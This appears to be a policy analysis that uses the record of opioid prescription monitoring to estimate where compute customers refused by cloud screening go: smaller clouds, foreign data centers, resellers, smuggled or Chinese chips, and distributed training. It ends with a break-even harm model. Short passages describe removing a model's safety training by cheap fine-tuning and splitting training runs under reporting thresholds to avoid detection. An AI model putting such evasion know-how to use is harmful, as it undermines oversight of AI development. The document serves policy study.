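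Dispensing also rose in the second county from the border, but did not change significantly in the third. The increase was larger in cities, in poorer counties and in states where more people used illegal drugs. This pattern fits people making short trips to places where pills were easy to get. It could also partly reflect other opioid laws that the mandate states passed at about the same time, because the model controls for monitoring in the county's own state but not in the neighboring state.

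Liu and Kyung claim that displacement cancelled the benefit of the mandates. They estimate that mandates removed about 3.1 million opioid prescriptions a year in the states that adopted them and added about 3.8 million in adjacent areas. The second number looks too high. If 3.8 million is a 7.56 percent increase, the border counties must have been dispensing about 50 million prescriptions a year. Balestra and colleagues give national totals of 255 million in 2012 and 153 million in 2019, so the 192 border counties in the full sample, about 6 percent of all US counties, would have accounted for a fifth to a third of the country's opioid prescriptions. The combined model may have used a larger percentage effect, but the claim that the policy achieved nothing nationally needs stronger support.

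### Patients with prescribers in other states

County totals cannot show who was buying. Balestra and colleagues could count patients with out-of-state prescribers because the insurance claims they used identify each prescriber's state. They defined a doctor shopper as someone with opioid prescriptions from at least three prescribers within three months, then counted how many of those prescribers were in another state.

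Their abstract says that long-term users evaded the restrictions by getting prescriptions from out-of-state doctors. The estimates behind it are more complicated. Where every neighboring state already had a database, opening one reduced the number of patients with at least two out-of-state prescribers by about a fifth. The reduction shrank by about 0.9 percentage points for each additional percentage point of neighboring states without a database. It would vanish when about a quarter of the neighbors had none:

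$$-23.6+0.9\times26\approx0$$

Beyond that point, the model predicts an increase. In-state doctor shopping fell by about 16 percent, and neighboring states' policies had no significant effect on it.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that patients traveled to avoid monitoring. If they had, those trips should have become less common once neighboring states were monitoring too. But residents of a state that already had a database used out-of-state prescribers about as often before their neighbors started monitoring as afterwards. The estimate also depends on the few states that opened databases late, as does the 14 percent fall in prescriptions.

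### When states shared their records

Even if every state has a database, a patient can see one doctor in Alder and another in Birch without either doctor noticing. Doctors can search another state's records only if both states have joined the same data-sharing service, of which there are two, and signed an agreement with each other. Lin, Wang and colleagues, in *Interstate data sharing of prescription drug monitoring programs and associated opioid prescriptions*, counted 23 states with some form of sharing in 2014, according to Guth and Zhang. Many of the agreements were one-way, and only Michigan and Indiana shared with all their neighbors.

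Sharing prescription data between states seems to have reduced prescribing further, but it may have made heroin more attractive to the people it caught. Data sharing was one feature of the stronger mandates studied by Kc and colleagues and of the "cooperative" programs studied by Martins and colleagues, and heroin deaths were higher under both. Sharing usually came with other changes, such as penalties or wider drug coverage, so neither result isolates its effect. Still, a patient whose last legal source was in the next state would have had more reason to try a dealer after losing it.

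### The cost of a drive and the cost of a login

For compute, the border studies suggest that legal displacement can be modest when switching providers is inconvenient. In Guth and Zhang's data, it was perhaps 2 to 10 percent of the reduction in sales, though it could be higher, and the e-prescribing study found it only within two counties of the border. Distance explains much of this, because a patient who switches to an out-of-state doctor has to drive for hours for every refill and find a doctor and a pharmacy willing to serve a stranger.

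A compute customer can open an account with a foreign provider without leaving the office. For someone who wants a few servers, that could take less effort than driving across a state border, so the border figures are probably too low for these customers. A developer that needs thousands of connected chips faces other obstacles, such as finding a data center with enough free capacity and trusting it with valuable code. The opioid data don't show how much those obstacles deter, because patients didn't have to find a pharmacy big enough to serve them.

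The border studies also measure sales in places, not the choices of refused people, so they cannot provide a switching rate like the one-in-six estimate for heroin. A rise of 100 prescriptions in a border county could come from 100 patients making one trip each or from one dealer making 100. This difference matters for a compute rule because one state-backed laboratory that moves could do more harm than hundreds of startups that move for convenience.

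## List the other places a refused compute customer can go

A customer who fails a provider's check could try a smaller cloud, a data center abroad, a reseller, chips of its own, or a network of other people's machines. Chinese companies have used several of these on a large scale since October 2022, when the US Commerce Department stopped most sales of advanced AI chips to China. They did so because they could not buy chips. Cloud providers did not have to refuse them, since US rules generally let them rent the same chips abroad until November 2026. Their case therefore shows how much compute these alternatives can supply, but not how often screened customers switch to them, which is the kind of rate the heroin studies tried to estimate.

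Most of the estimates below measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025.

### Smaller and specialist clouds

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29 percent was about 5.8 million H100 equivalents. Roughly 1.8 million of those were in China, and xAI had around 660,000. All other clouds, laboratories, universities and governments had a little over 3 million between them.

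Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, own an unknown share of those 3 million. Even a small share would be plenty for the customers a screening rule targets. One percent of that total could serve more than 40 customers with 757 H100s each, the most a Chinese company can rent at one data center without triggering the November rule. It is harder to tell how much capacity is idle, because AI companies sign long contracts for new capacity before it opens.

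*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that about 9 million H100e are open to commercial renters. The estimate starts with all 20 million H100e, then subtracts chips sold to China or to buyers that don't run clouds, and compute that clouds set aside for US frontier laboratories. The smaller providers have at most about 3 million H100e between them, so the largest providers must hold well over half of what is for rent. A refused customer who wants thousands of connected chips therefore has far fewer places to ask than the total suggests.

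Price is not much of an obstacle. In 2025 specialist clouds commonly advertised an H100 for $2 to $3 an hour, often less than the largest clouds' list prices. At $2 an hour per H100, a server with eight of them costs about $11,500 a month.

A small cloud rental often needs little more than an email address and a payment card. Contracts typically make customers promise to obey export and sanctions law, but a dishonest customer can make that promise anyway. Providers decide whether to check, and there is no public count of how many do. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls Chinese access to neoclouds the least understood part of the subject. It cites many anecdotes of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for compute, but has no figure for how many neoclouds agreed. The four largest American clouds also would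 not disclose what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China.

There is no public evidence that customers refused by a large cloud moved to a small one, and little chance of finding any, because providers don't publish their refusals or new accounts. Since November, the risk of losing their supply of Nvidia chips has given neoclouds a strong reason to check whether a customer is Chinese-owned. It doesn't give them a strong reason to check for ransomware gangs.

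### Data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere

In a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued against a blanket ban on renting AI chips to China, partly because it would push demand to less-regulated countries. A footnote pointed out that Singapore had just supplied 15 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Washington did not impose the ban, and a great deal of Chinese demand went to Southeast Asia anyway, which is the closest thing to a test of their warning.

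#### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk added up the compute that Chinese companies could use from every source.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

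The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random thousands of times and measures the spread of the totals. The inputs were known or reported clusters, the largest being one that Oracle built for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, plus a multiplier for unreported clusters. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently estimated how much compute Chinese models need and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement supports the total but is much weaker evidence for the split, because an error in rented compute could cancel one in smuggled chips.

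King's range is wider, from the 670,000 H100e in press reports to 9 million, which would require Chinese companies to have rented every available chip on earth. King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom. Taking the two estimates together, a fair guess is roughly 0.7 to 1 million H100e, about as many chips as China makes for itself.

Chinese developers seem able to train large models on this compute, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. During training, chips mostly exchange data with one another inside a building, and the customer only has to deliver the training data and collect the model. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was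 verifying the report. The Carnegie Endowment also found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models in the region.

European providers also lease compute to Chinese customers. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion in such deals with customers including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. At about 40,000 TPP each, the chips total 20 times the November threshold.

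#### What Megaspeed's records contain

The most detailed evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 totaling US$13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion). That total overstates the business done because the entries include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions.

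A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries:

- a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and another of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, both under an agreement running to March 2028
- a supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion for 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by the end of February 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second)
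- a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules.

Megaspeed's hardware purchases match some of these numbers closely. In July 2025 its Malaysian subsidiary recorded an order for 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, or $3.2 million each, which is about what a rack of 72 chips costs. If each chip performs 2.5 petaflops, then

$$249\times72\times2.5=44{,}820$$

which is exactly the capacity in the $1.1 billion supplement. The subsidiary also bought 2,248 servers with H200 chips, the same number as in the $445 million agreement. It seems that Megaspeed was buying particular machines for this one customer. An ordinary cloud would buy a stock of machines and let whoever came along rent them.

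The match also gives a rough price. Those racks hold 17,928 chips, or about 45,000 H100e. If the $1.1 billion is the whole rent from the end of February 2026 to March 2028, about 18,250 hours, the price is

$$\frac{\$1.1\text{ billion}}{17{,}928\times18{,}250}\approx\$3.36$$

per chip-hour, or around $1.35 per H100e-hour. The supplement may run longer, or may cover only part of the rent, so this could be off by a wide margin in either direction. It does suggest that a large Chinese company was not paying a heavy premium to rent outside China.

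The sites were also large. One Malaysian agreement, worth $897 million over seven years, was for 96 megawatts, enough to power roughly 70,000 H100s.

Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who ended up using the equipment, or whether Megaspeed had any export licenses it needed. The records do not show chips reaching China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

#### Who checked Megaspeed, and when

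Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 and made an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its blacklist seventeen months later, on November 23, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason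 as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The rule does not allege that diversion took place, and Alibaba disputes Apex's listing.

The closest public example of a refused customer turning elsewhere is Megaspeed's order for 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, a month after Nvidia cut it off. The order went to Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Aivres may not have been a new supplier, though. Megaspeed recorded several other large orders with it, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Aivres and Nvidia as Megaspeed's two sources. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres. If the modules did arrive, Megaspeed could still get Nvidia's chips through another company after Nvidia itself had refused to supply it.

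### Resellers and brokers

Some intermediaries resell cloud time and others resell chips. Cloud resellers matter more for customer screening, because a cloud that screens its own customers may see only the reseller. Based on more than 50 public tender documents, Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud as the provider and used Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent one eight-chip server for about ten weeks.

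These were universities and research institutes doing something US law allowed, and they used intermediaries openly, in public documents. The case therefore shows that the channel exists and is easy to use at small scale, but not how often people use it to hide. There is also no estimate of its capacity, which in principle is as large as that of the clouds behind it.

The enforcement cases are nearly all about hardware. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with moving at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology through Southeast Asia toward China. More than $500 million of it moved between April and mid-May 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Prosecutors did not name the Southeast Asian buyer, but Bloomberg Law's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled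 to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified it as a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort and reported that US officials suspected Alibaba was one of several end customers. Alibaba says it has no business ties with any of the companies involved and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

Southeast Asian governments have begun to act on their own. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware). At eight chips per server, that would be more than 7,000 chips.

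### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

A customer that owns its chips needs no provider. Epoch AI estimated in an April 2026 report that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

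The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. It discounts that figure for errors, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, although both depend partly on guesswork.

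The detection rate is the weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists found about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100e in its list of diversion cases. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from the gap between the roughly 136,000 Nvidia chips that Bloomberg found the company had imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia's inspectors could account for. Epoch AI's model allows for none of the missing 50,000 having reached China. Bloomberg has since reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, but that does not establish where the chips came from.

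Customs data offer an independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 H100s if the importers declared black-market prices, or 105,000 if they declared ordinary prices. C4ADS found far less in documents that name the chips: 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought in about six months. Most smuggling evidently leaves little trace in such records.

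#### The cost of owning chips

Smuggled chips cost more, but not prohibitively so. Megaspeed's bulk orders cost about $30,500 per H100 or H200, assuming eight chips in each server. In three of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100-class chips sold for about $48,000 to $52,000 each. Over four years of constant use, a $50,000 chip costs $1.43 an hour and a $30,500 chip 87 cents, before electricity, buildings and staff. Both are below a typical rental price. The main drawbacks are the risk of seizure and the loss of Nvidia's technical support, which ChinaTalk thinks could make large clusters of smuggled chips hard to keep running.

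#### Did tighter rules raise smuggling?

In April 2025 the United States began requiring licenses to export the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The Financial Times then reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in about three months. The report alone does not show that smuggling rose, so it is not clear evidence of displacement. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100 equivalents, and its estimates imply that about 52,000 were already arriving each quarter at the end of 2024.

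Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but part of that increase comes from its model's assumption that sellers could handle more chips while the H20 was banned. Better chips explain some of the rest, since the same number of smuggled chips provided more compute in 2025. There is strong evidence that chip controls created a large smuggling trade, because there was no reason to smuggle legal chips. How much smuggling changes in response to any single rule remains uncertain.

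#### Chips made in China

A refused customer can also turn to Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, whose customers the Chinese government can screen but the US government cannot. ChinaTalk puts their capacity at about 900,000 H100 equivalents, but the chips are worse for training than that number implies. Judging from Chinese job advertisements, Epoch AI guesses that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

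Chinese clouds are a limited replacement, for now, for a Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia. Criminal groups from outside China are also unlikely to use them, because that would mean trusting a provider that answers to Beijing.

### Training over the internet

A decentralized network joins computers in different places, often with different owners, to train one model. This worries people who want to regulate compute because there may be no single provider to screen customers. Physical limits have so far kept these networks small.

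When thousands of chips train a model together, each works on its own share of the data and calculates changes to the model's weights. The chips then average their changes before the next step, so that every copy of the model stays identical. For a model with 72 billion weights, one set of changes takes up 144 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. A data-center server with eight fast network links can send that in under half a second, but an internet connection of one gigabit per second takes 19 minutes. At that speed, a run of 50,000 steps would take almost two years just to send the data.

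In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo that synchronizes far less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps, then sends only the net change in its weights. The sites average these changes and continue training. Sending less precise numbers reduces traffic further. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup, synchronized every 100 steps with 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which cuts traffic by a factor of 100 × 4 = 400. For the 72-billion-parameter model on the same slow connection, that schedule would take about six seconds per step instead of 19 minutes.

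The drawback of this saving is that copies trained separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each one learned. The problem grows with the number of sites.

#### The largest runs

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model finished in November 2024 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when all the sites were in the United States. INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, had 32 billion parameters, but Prime Intellect built it by improving a finished Alibaba model with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores. That suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do alone.

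In November 2025, the company, the best-known advocate of decentralized training, used a single data center for INTELLECT-3, its most capable model. It built on a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters and used a cluster of 512 H200s, which would also have been about a third below the November threshold.

The largest run over the internet that its developers had reported by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, from a project called Templar that rewards participants through a blockchain. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text, and the run used about 1.1 trillion tokens:

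$$6\times(72\times10^{9})\times(1.1\times10^{12})\approx4.8\times10^{23}$$

That is about a fifth of the computation 757 H100s could do in 90 days, and one forty-fourth of the estimated computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, also from 2023.

Late in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. It also estimated that their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier, and at those rates the gap would close in about five years. Growth between two more recent runs was slower. By the formula above, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much 16 months later, which is less than fivefold growth per year. Two runs are weak evidence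 of a trend, but they give no sign that these networks will catch up with the frontier soon.

#### What a network offers a refused customer

A refused customer would also get little from joining a public training network. Everyone in it helps train the same model, and the result is usually public, so it is no use to a military laboratory that needs secrecy or a gang that wants its own model. Participants in a run like Covenant-72B's also need data-center chips, and many people who have those chips rent them from a cloud provider.

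The more worrying case is a single developer training a model across chips in several data centers. In a 2025 paper, Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan called this "distributed" training and the volunteer kind "decentralized". They warned that training methods that need little communication make it easier to split a run among clusters that each stay under a reporting threshold, and harder to detect or shut down the whole run. No refused customer is publicly known to have done this. A developer could more plausibly train a dangerous model this way than through a volunteer network, because it would keep control of the weights and need only a handful of sites with good connections.

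### Running a finished model

Most of the limits above apply to training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can skip that stage, and needs only enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to get answers. The memory is easy to work out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Stored in 4-bit numbers, or half a byte each, they take up

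$$10^{12}\times0.5\text{ bytes}=500\text{ gigabytes}$$

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model fits on one server with some left over. Smaller open-weight models run on a single chip, and some run on a good home computer.

One server costs around $11,500 a month to rent at $2 per chip-hour, or about $245,000 to buy at the prices Megaspeed paid. There are hundreds of thousands of such servers outside the five largest companies. The job advertisements suggest that Chinese chips are also good enough for this work. The models keep improving too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking open-weight releases from China.

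A hacking group refused by one provider can therefore try dozens of others, buy a server, or use a cloud account stolen from a legitimate customer. Identity checks on new customers would not catch the stolen account. There are no public data on how often any of these happens after a refusal. Providers rarely refuse a customer who wants a single server, and rarely know what became of one they did refuse. This kind of user has so many alternatives that the effect of screening depends almost entirely on how much trouble the user will take.

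### How the channels compare

The table lists the channels from largest to smallest, with resellers last because nobody has measured their capacity. The first two rows overlap, since many foreign data centers belong to neoclouds.

| Channel | Capacity | Cost | Visibility to US authorities | Evidence of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller and specialist clouds | Up to about 3 million H100e, much of it already under contract | $2 to $3 per H100-hour in 2025 | Medium: the provider has billing records but may not verify identity | None measured |
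| Foreign data centers with Chinese tenants | About 1 million H100e (ChinaTalk) | Perhaps $1.35 per H100e-hour, from Megaspeed's records | Low until November 2026, higher now that chip sellers must ask about tenants | Large, after chip controls |
| Chinese-made chips | About 900,000 H100e (ChinaTalk) | No comparable price | Very low, though visible to Beijing | Growing use, after chip controls |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 H100e (Epoch AI) | About $50,000 per H100, against $30,500 in bulk | Very low until an investigation begins | Large, after chip controls |
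| Decentralized networks | Largest reported run about 4.8 × 10²³ operations | Participants supply the chips, sometimes for a reward | Mixed: public runs are easy to see, but participants can be anonymous | None |
| Resellers of cloud time | Unknown, and part of the capacity above | About $28,000 in one university's purchase | Low: the cloud may see only the reseller | At least 11 Chinese organizations sought restricted technology or cloud services, after chip controls |

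## Test the comparison and make the forecast

The opioid studies suggest that, very roughly, one in six refused patients turned to heroin. Nobody has measured what share of refused compute customers move to unmonitored providers. Using the opioid figure for compute would mean assuming that a military laboratory or a ransomware gang reacts to a refusal much as a patient did. Some of the reasons why patients switched, and why switching killed so many of them, also apply to compute. Where they don't, a forecaster has to make assumptions and test how much the forecast depends on them.

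### Two views of where refused customers go

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves activity from places where someone can audit it to informal, offshore and illegal ones. Combining restrictions with monitored, subsidized cloud access would keep more users under oversight, although people who set out to evade it would still leave.

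Gomes supports this with two examples. In 2025, US authorities broke up a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. Neither example involves customer screening. The smugglers were getting around a ban on sales, and the survey shows that some people break bans but not how many obey them.

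The worry about lawful customers is that they would move to foreign clouds. Heim and Egan thought that if the United States acted alone, global cloud companies might lose customers and move their business into foreign entities. Allison and Triolo add that a unilateral American rule could strengthen European politicians who want to restrict US clouds and favor local ones. Nobody has been able to test these predictions, made in 2023 and 2024, because the identity rule they concern never took effect.

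Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the most dangerous models need so much compute that governments could trace the chips and stop the training. One limit they mention is a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That would take about 101,000 H100s at peak speed, some 130 times the November threshold, and a customer of that size could not hide at a small cloud provider. But their plan combines customer checks with a global registry of chips, production limits and restrictions built into the hardware, and they warn that the whole system could collapse if any of its main parts were missing.

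The two views conflict less than they seem to. Gomes focuses mostly on people downloading and adapting finished models, while Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mostly on training new ones. Where a refused customer can go depends heavily on whether it wants to adapt an existing model or train a new one.

### How well the opioid record fits

#### Dependence

Balestra and colleagues cite a theoretical model by the economist Holger Strulik in which a fully rational patient who loses a prescription quits, while an addicted patient who is not fully rational switches to heroin. A Cato Institute research brief on the 2010 change to OxyContin similarly predicts more switching in places where opioid misuse was already common and heroin was easier to get.

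Losing access to compute doesn't cause withdrawal symptoms, so a startup that loses its chips can delay a project, use a smaller model or pay for access to someone else's. Organizations seek compute more persistently when they have a goal they won't abandon and money to pursue it. Chinese buyers paid a premium of more than 60 percent for smuggled chips, which suggests that many would rather pay than go without.

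The one-in-six estimate averages dependent patients together with everyone else, so it is probably too low for a state laboratory and too high for a startup with a vague idea.

#### A close and cheap substitute

Heroin was a good substitute for pills, but users had to adjust to a drug of unknown strength. For cloud customers, the switch is easier, because one H100 is a perfect substitute for another and a customer may hardly notice whether the chip is in Virginia or Jakarta. Customers also have many places to rent chips. Gomes cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that public clouds offered AI-capable chips in 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

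*Prices and Policies in Opioid Markets* (2022) formally sets out Mulligan's argument that restricting pills raises total opioid use only when the illegal source is cheaper by a large enough margin. Unscreened compute, by contrast, is rarely much cheaper, so refused customers will mostly end up with the same amount of compute or less. Any rise in harm therefore has to come from what they do with it when nobody is monitoring them.

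#### A substitute that is more dangerous per user

After the databases opened, there were 7.6 percent more hospital admissions for heroin poisoning but 25.5 percent more days in hospital. Balestra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inexperienced heroin users were overdosing more severely. They also cite Evans, Lieber and Power, who found that after the OxyContin change, about one person died from heroin for each prescription opioid death it prevented. Because far fewer people switched to heroin than stopped getting pills, Balestra and colleagues conclude that each person who switched faced a much higher risk of dying.

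Compute has no equivalent of a stronger or contaminated dose. Chips do the same calculations in screened and unscreened data centers, and switching providers doesn't make the user more skilled. But an unmonitored provider won't notice suspicious behavior, report it or close the account. Unmonitored compute is more dangerous only to the extent that a monitoring provider would have done those things.

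#### New and established users

First-time patients who were refused opioids had little reason to go to the trouble of finding a dealer. For compute, being new makes little difference to someone who wants one server, because they can easily try another provider. A newcomer that wants thousands of chips faces much larger obstacles.

Established compute customers are more like long-term patients, because they have staff, data and half-finished models that lose value without chips. The November rule affects many such customers, because data centers with large Chinese tenants have until February 17 to get a license. Doctors cut off some long-term patients without tapering their doses, and Balestra and colleagues think the abruptness may have pushed people to illegal drugs. The compute rule's 90 days' notice makes the cutoff less abrupt, but it also gives tenants time to arrange a replacement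 that no American authority will see.

#### Harm that grows with scale

A user who finds only a little heroin is still in danger because a single dose can kill, but a developer can't train a frontier model with only a little compute. Training DeepSeek's V3 on 100 H100s would take more than three years, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

Egan and Heim expected AI customers to fall into two clusters, with most using far less compute than a frontier model needs and a few using far more. If so, lowering the threshold would lead providers to refuse many small customers, who have dozens of other places to go, rather than only a few large ones, who have few.

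The protection that scale provides weakens over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better training methods will make any fixed limit outdated. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. 757 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could train that model in 39 days.

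The amount of compute required offers almost no protection against people who adapt a finished model. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who undid a commercial model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Using the adapted model can still take a lot of compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that cloud providers could, in principle, look for unusual usage patterns from people who run a model extensively to find security holes in code. Such monitoring would catch a large operation but not a gang with one server.

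#### Losing sight of the user

Researchers found the harm to patients who turned to heroin because those patients, though no longer in the prescription database, could still appear in hospital records or on death certificates. A compute customer who moves to an unmonitored provider may leave no trace. The victim of a cyberattack often can't tell where the attacker rented a server, and a military laboratory has no reason to publish its results.

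A cloud provider can learn a good deal from its records about how much computing its customers use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers multiply the number of chips each customer uses by the chips' peak speed, the time they are active and the share of peak speed actually used, then report the total to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice a year. A provider can no longer collect this information about a customer who leaves.

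For now, when a customer moves to an unmonitored provider, authorities mostly lose a name, a payment record and a measure of how much compute the customer rents. They lose little information about the content of the work, because providers know little about it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that monitoring what hardware renters run might require advances in confidential computing, a set of techniques that protect data even while a chip processes it.

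### When a screening rule increases total harm

The comparison leaves three unknowns. Among refused customers, let $b$ be the share that moves to another screened provider and $c$ the share that moves to an unmonitored one, while the rest give up. Let a monitored user do 1 unit of harm, an unmonitored user $r$ units, and a customer who gives up none.

If every refused customer had stayed where it was, the average harm would have been 1. After the refusals, it is $b + cr$. Total harm therefore rises if

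$$b+cr>1,\quad\text{or}\quad cr>1-b$$

The value of $r$ at which harm neither rises nor falls is the break-even ratio:

$$r^{*}=\frac{1-b}{c}$$

Suppose a screening rule refuses 60 customers. If 10 move to unmonitored providers and the other 50 give up, the rule increases total harm only if the 10 become, on average, more than six times as harmful as before. Now suppose 30 find another screened provider and carry on as before, 10 move to unmonitored providers and 20 give up. The rule has then removed the original harm of only 30 customers, so the 10 cancel its benefit if they become three times as harmful.

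| Share that goes unmonitored ($c$) | Nobody finds another screened provider | A quarter do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 16 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| One in six | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| One in two | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the bottom-right corner nobody gives up, so the rule fails if moving makes users even slightly more harmful.

#### What unchanged opioid deaths imply

Total opioid deaths stayed about the same after states opened their databases, so if deaths measure harm, $b + cr = 1$. If $b$ is also zero and $c$ is one in six, then $r = 6$, meaning that a person who switched to heroin would have been six times as likely to die as before.

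The calculation illustrates the formula and is not an estimate. With Balestra and colleagues' range of 0.06 to 0.26 for the switching rate, the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 17. Some patients found doctors in other states, so $b$ was above zero and the ratio should be lower. The death totals also include people who never had a prescription to lose, such as those already using heroin when fentanyl arrived.

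#### When the most dangerous users are the ones who move

The formula also treats all refused users as equally harmful before they move, which matters even more for compute. Suppose ten of the 60 refused customers account for half of the harm. If those ten move and the other fifty give up, total harm rises once moving makes the ten more than twice as harmful. The break-even ratio drops from 6 to 2, although the share that moved is still one in six. If the ten had accounted for 95 percent of the harm, the ratio would be 1.05.

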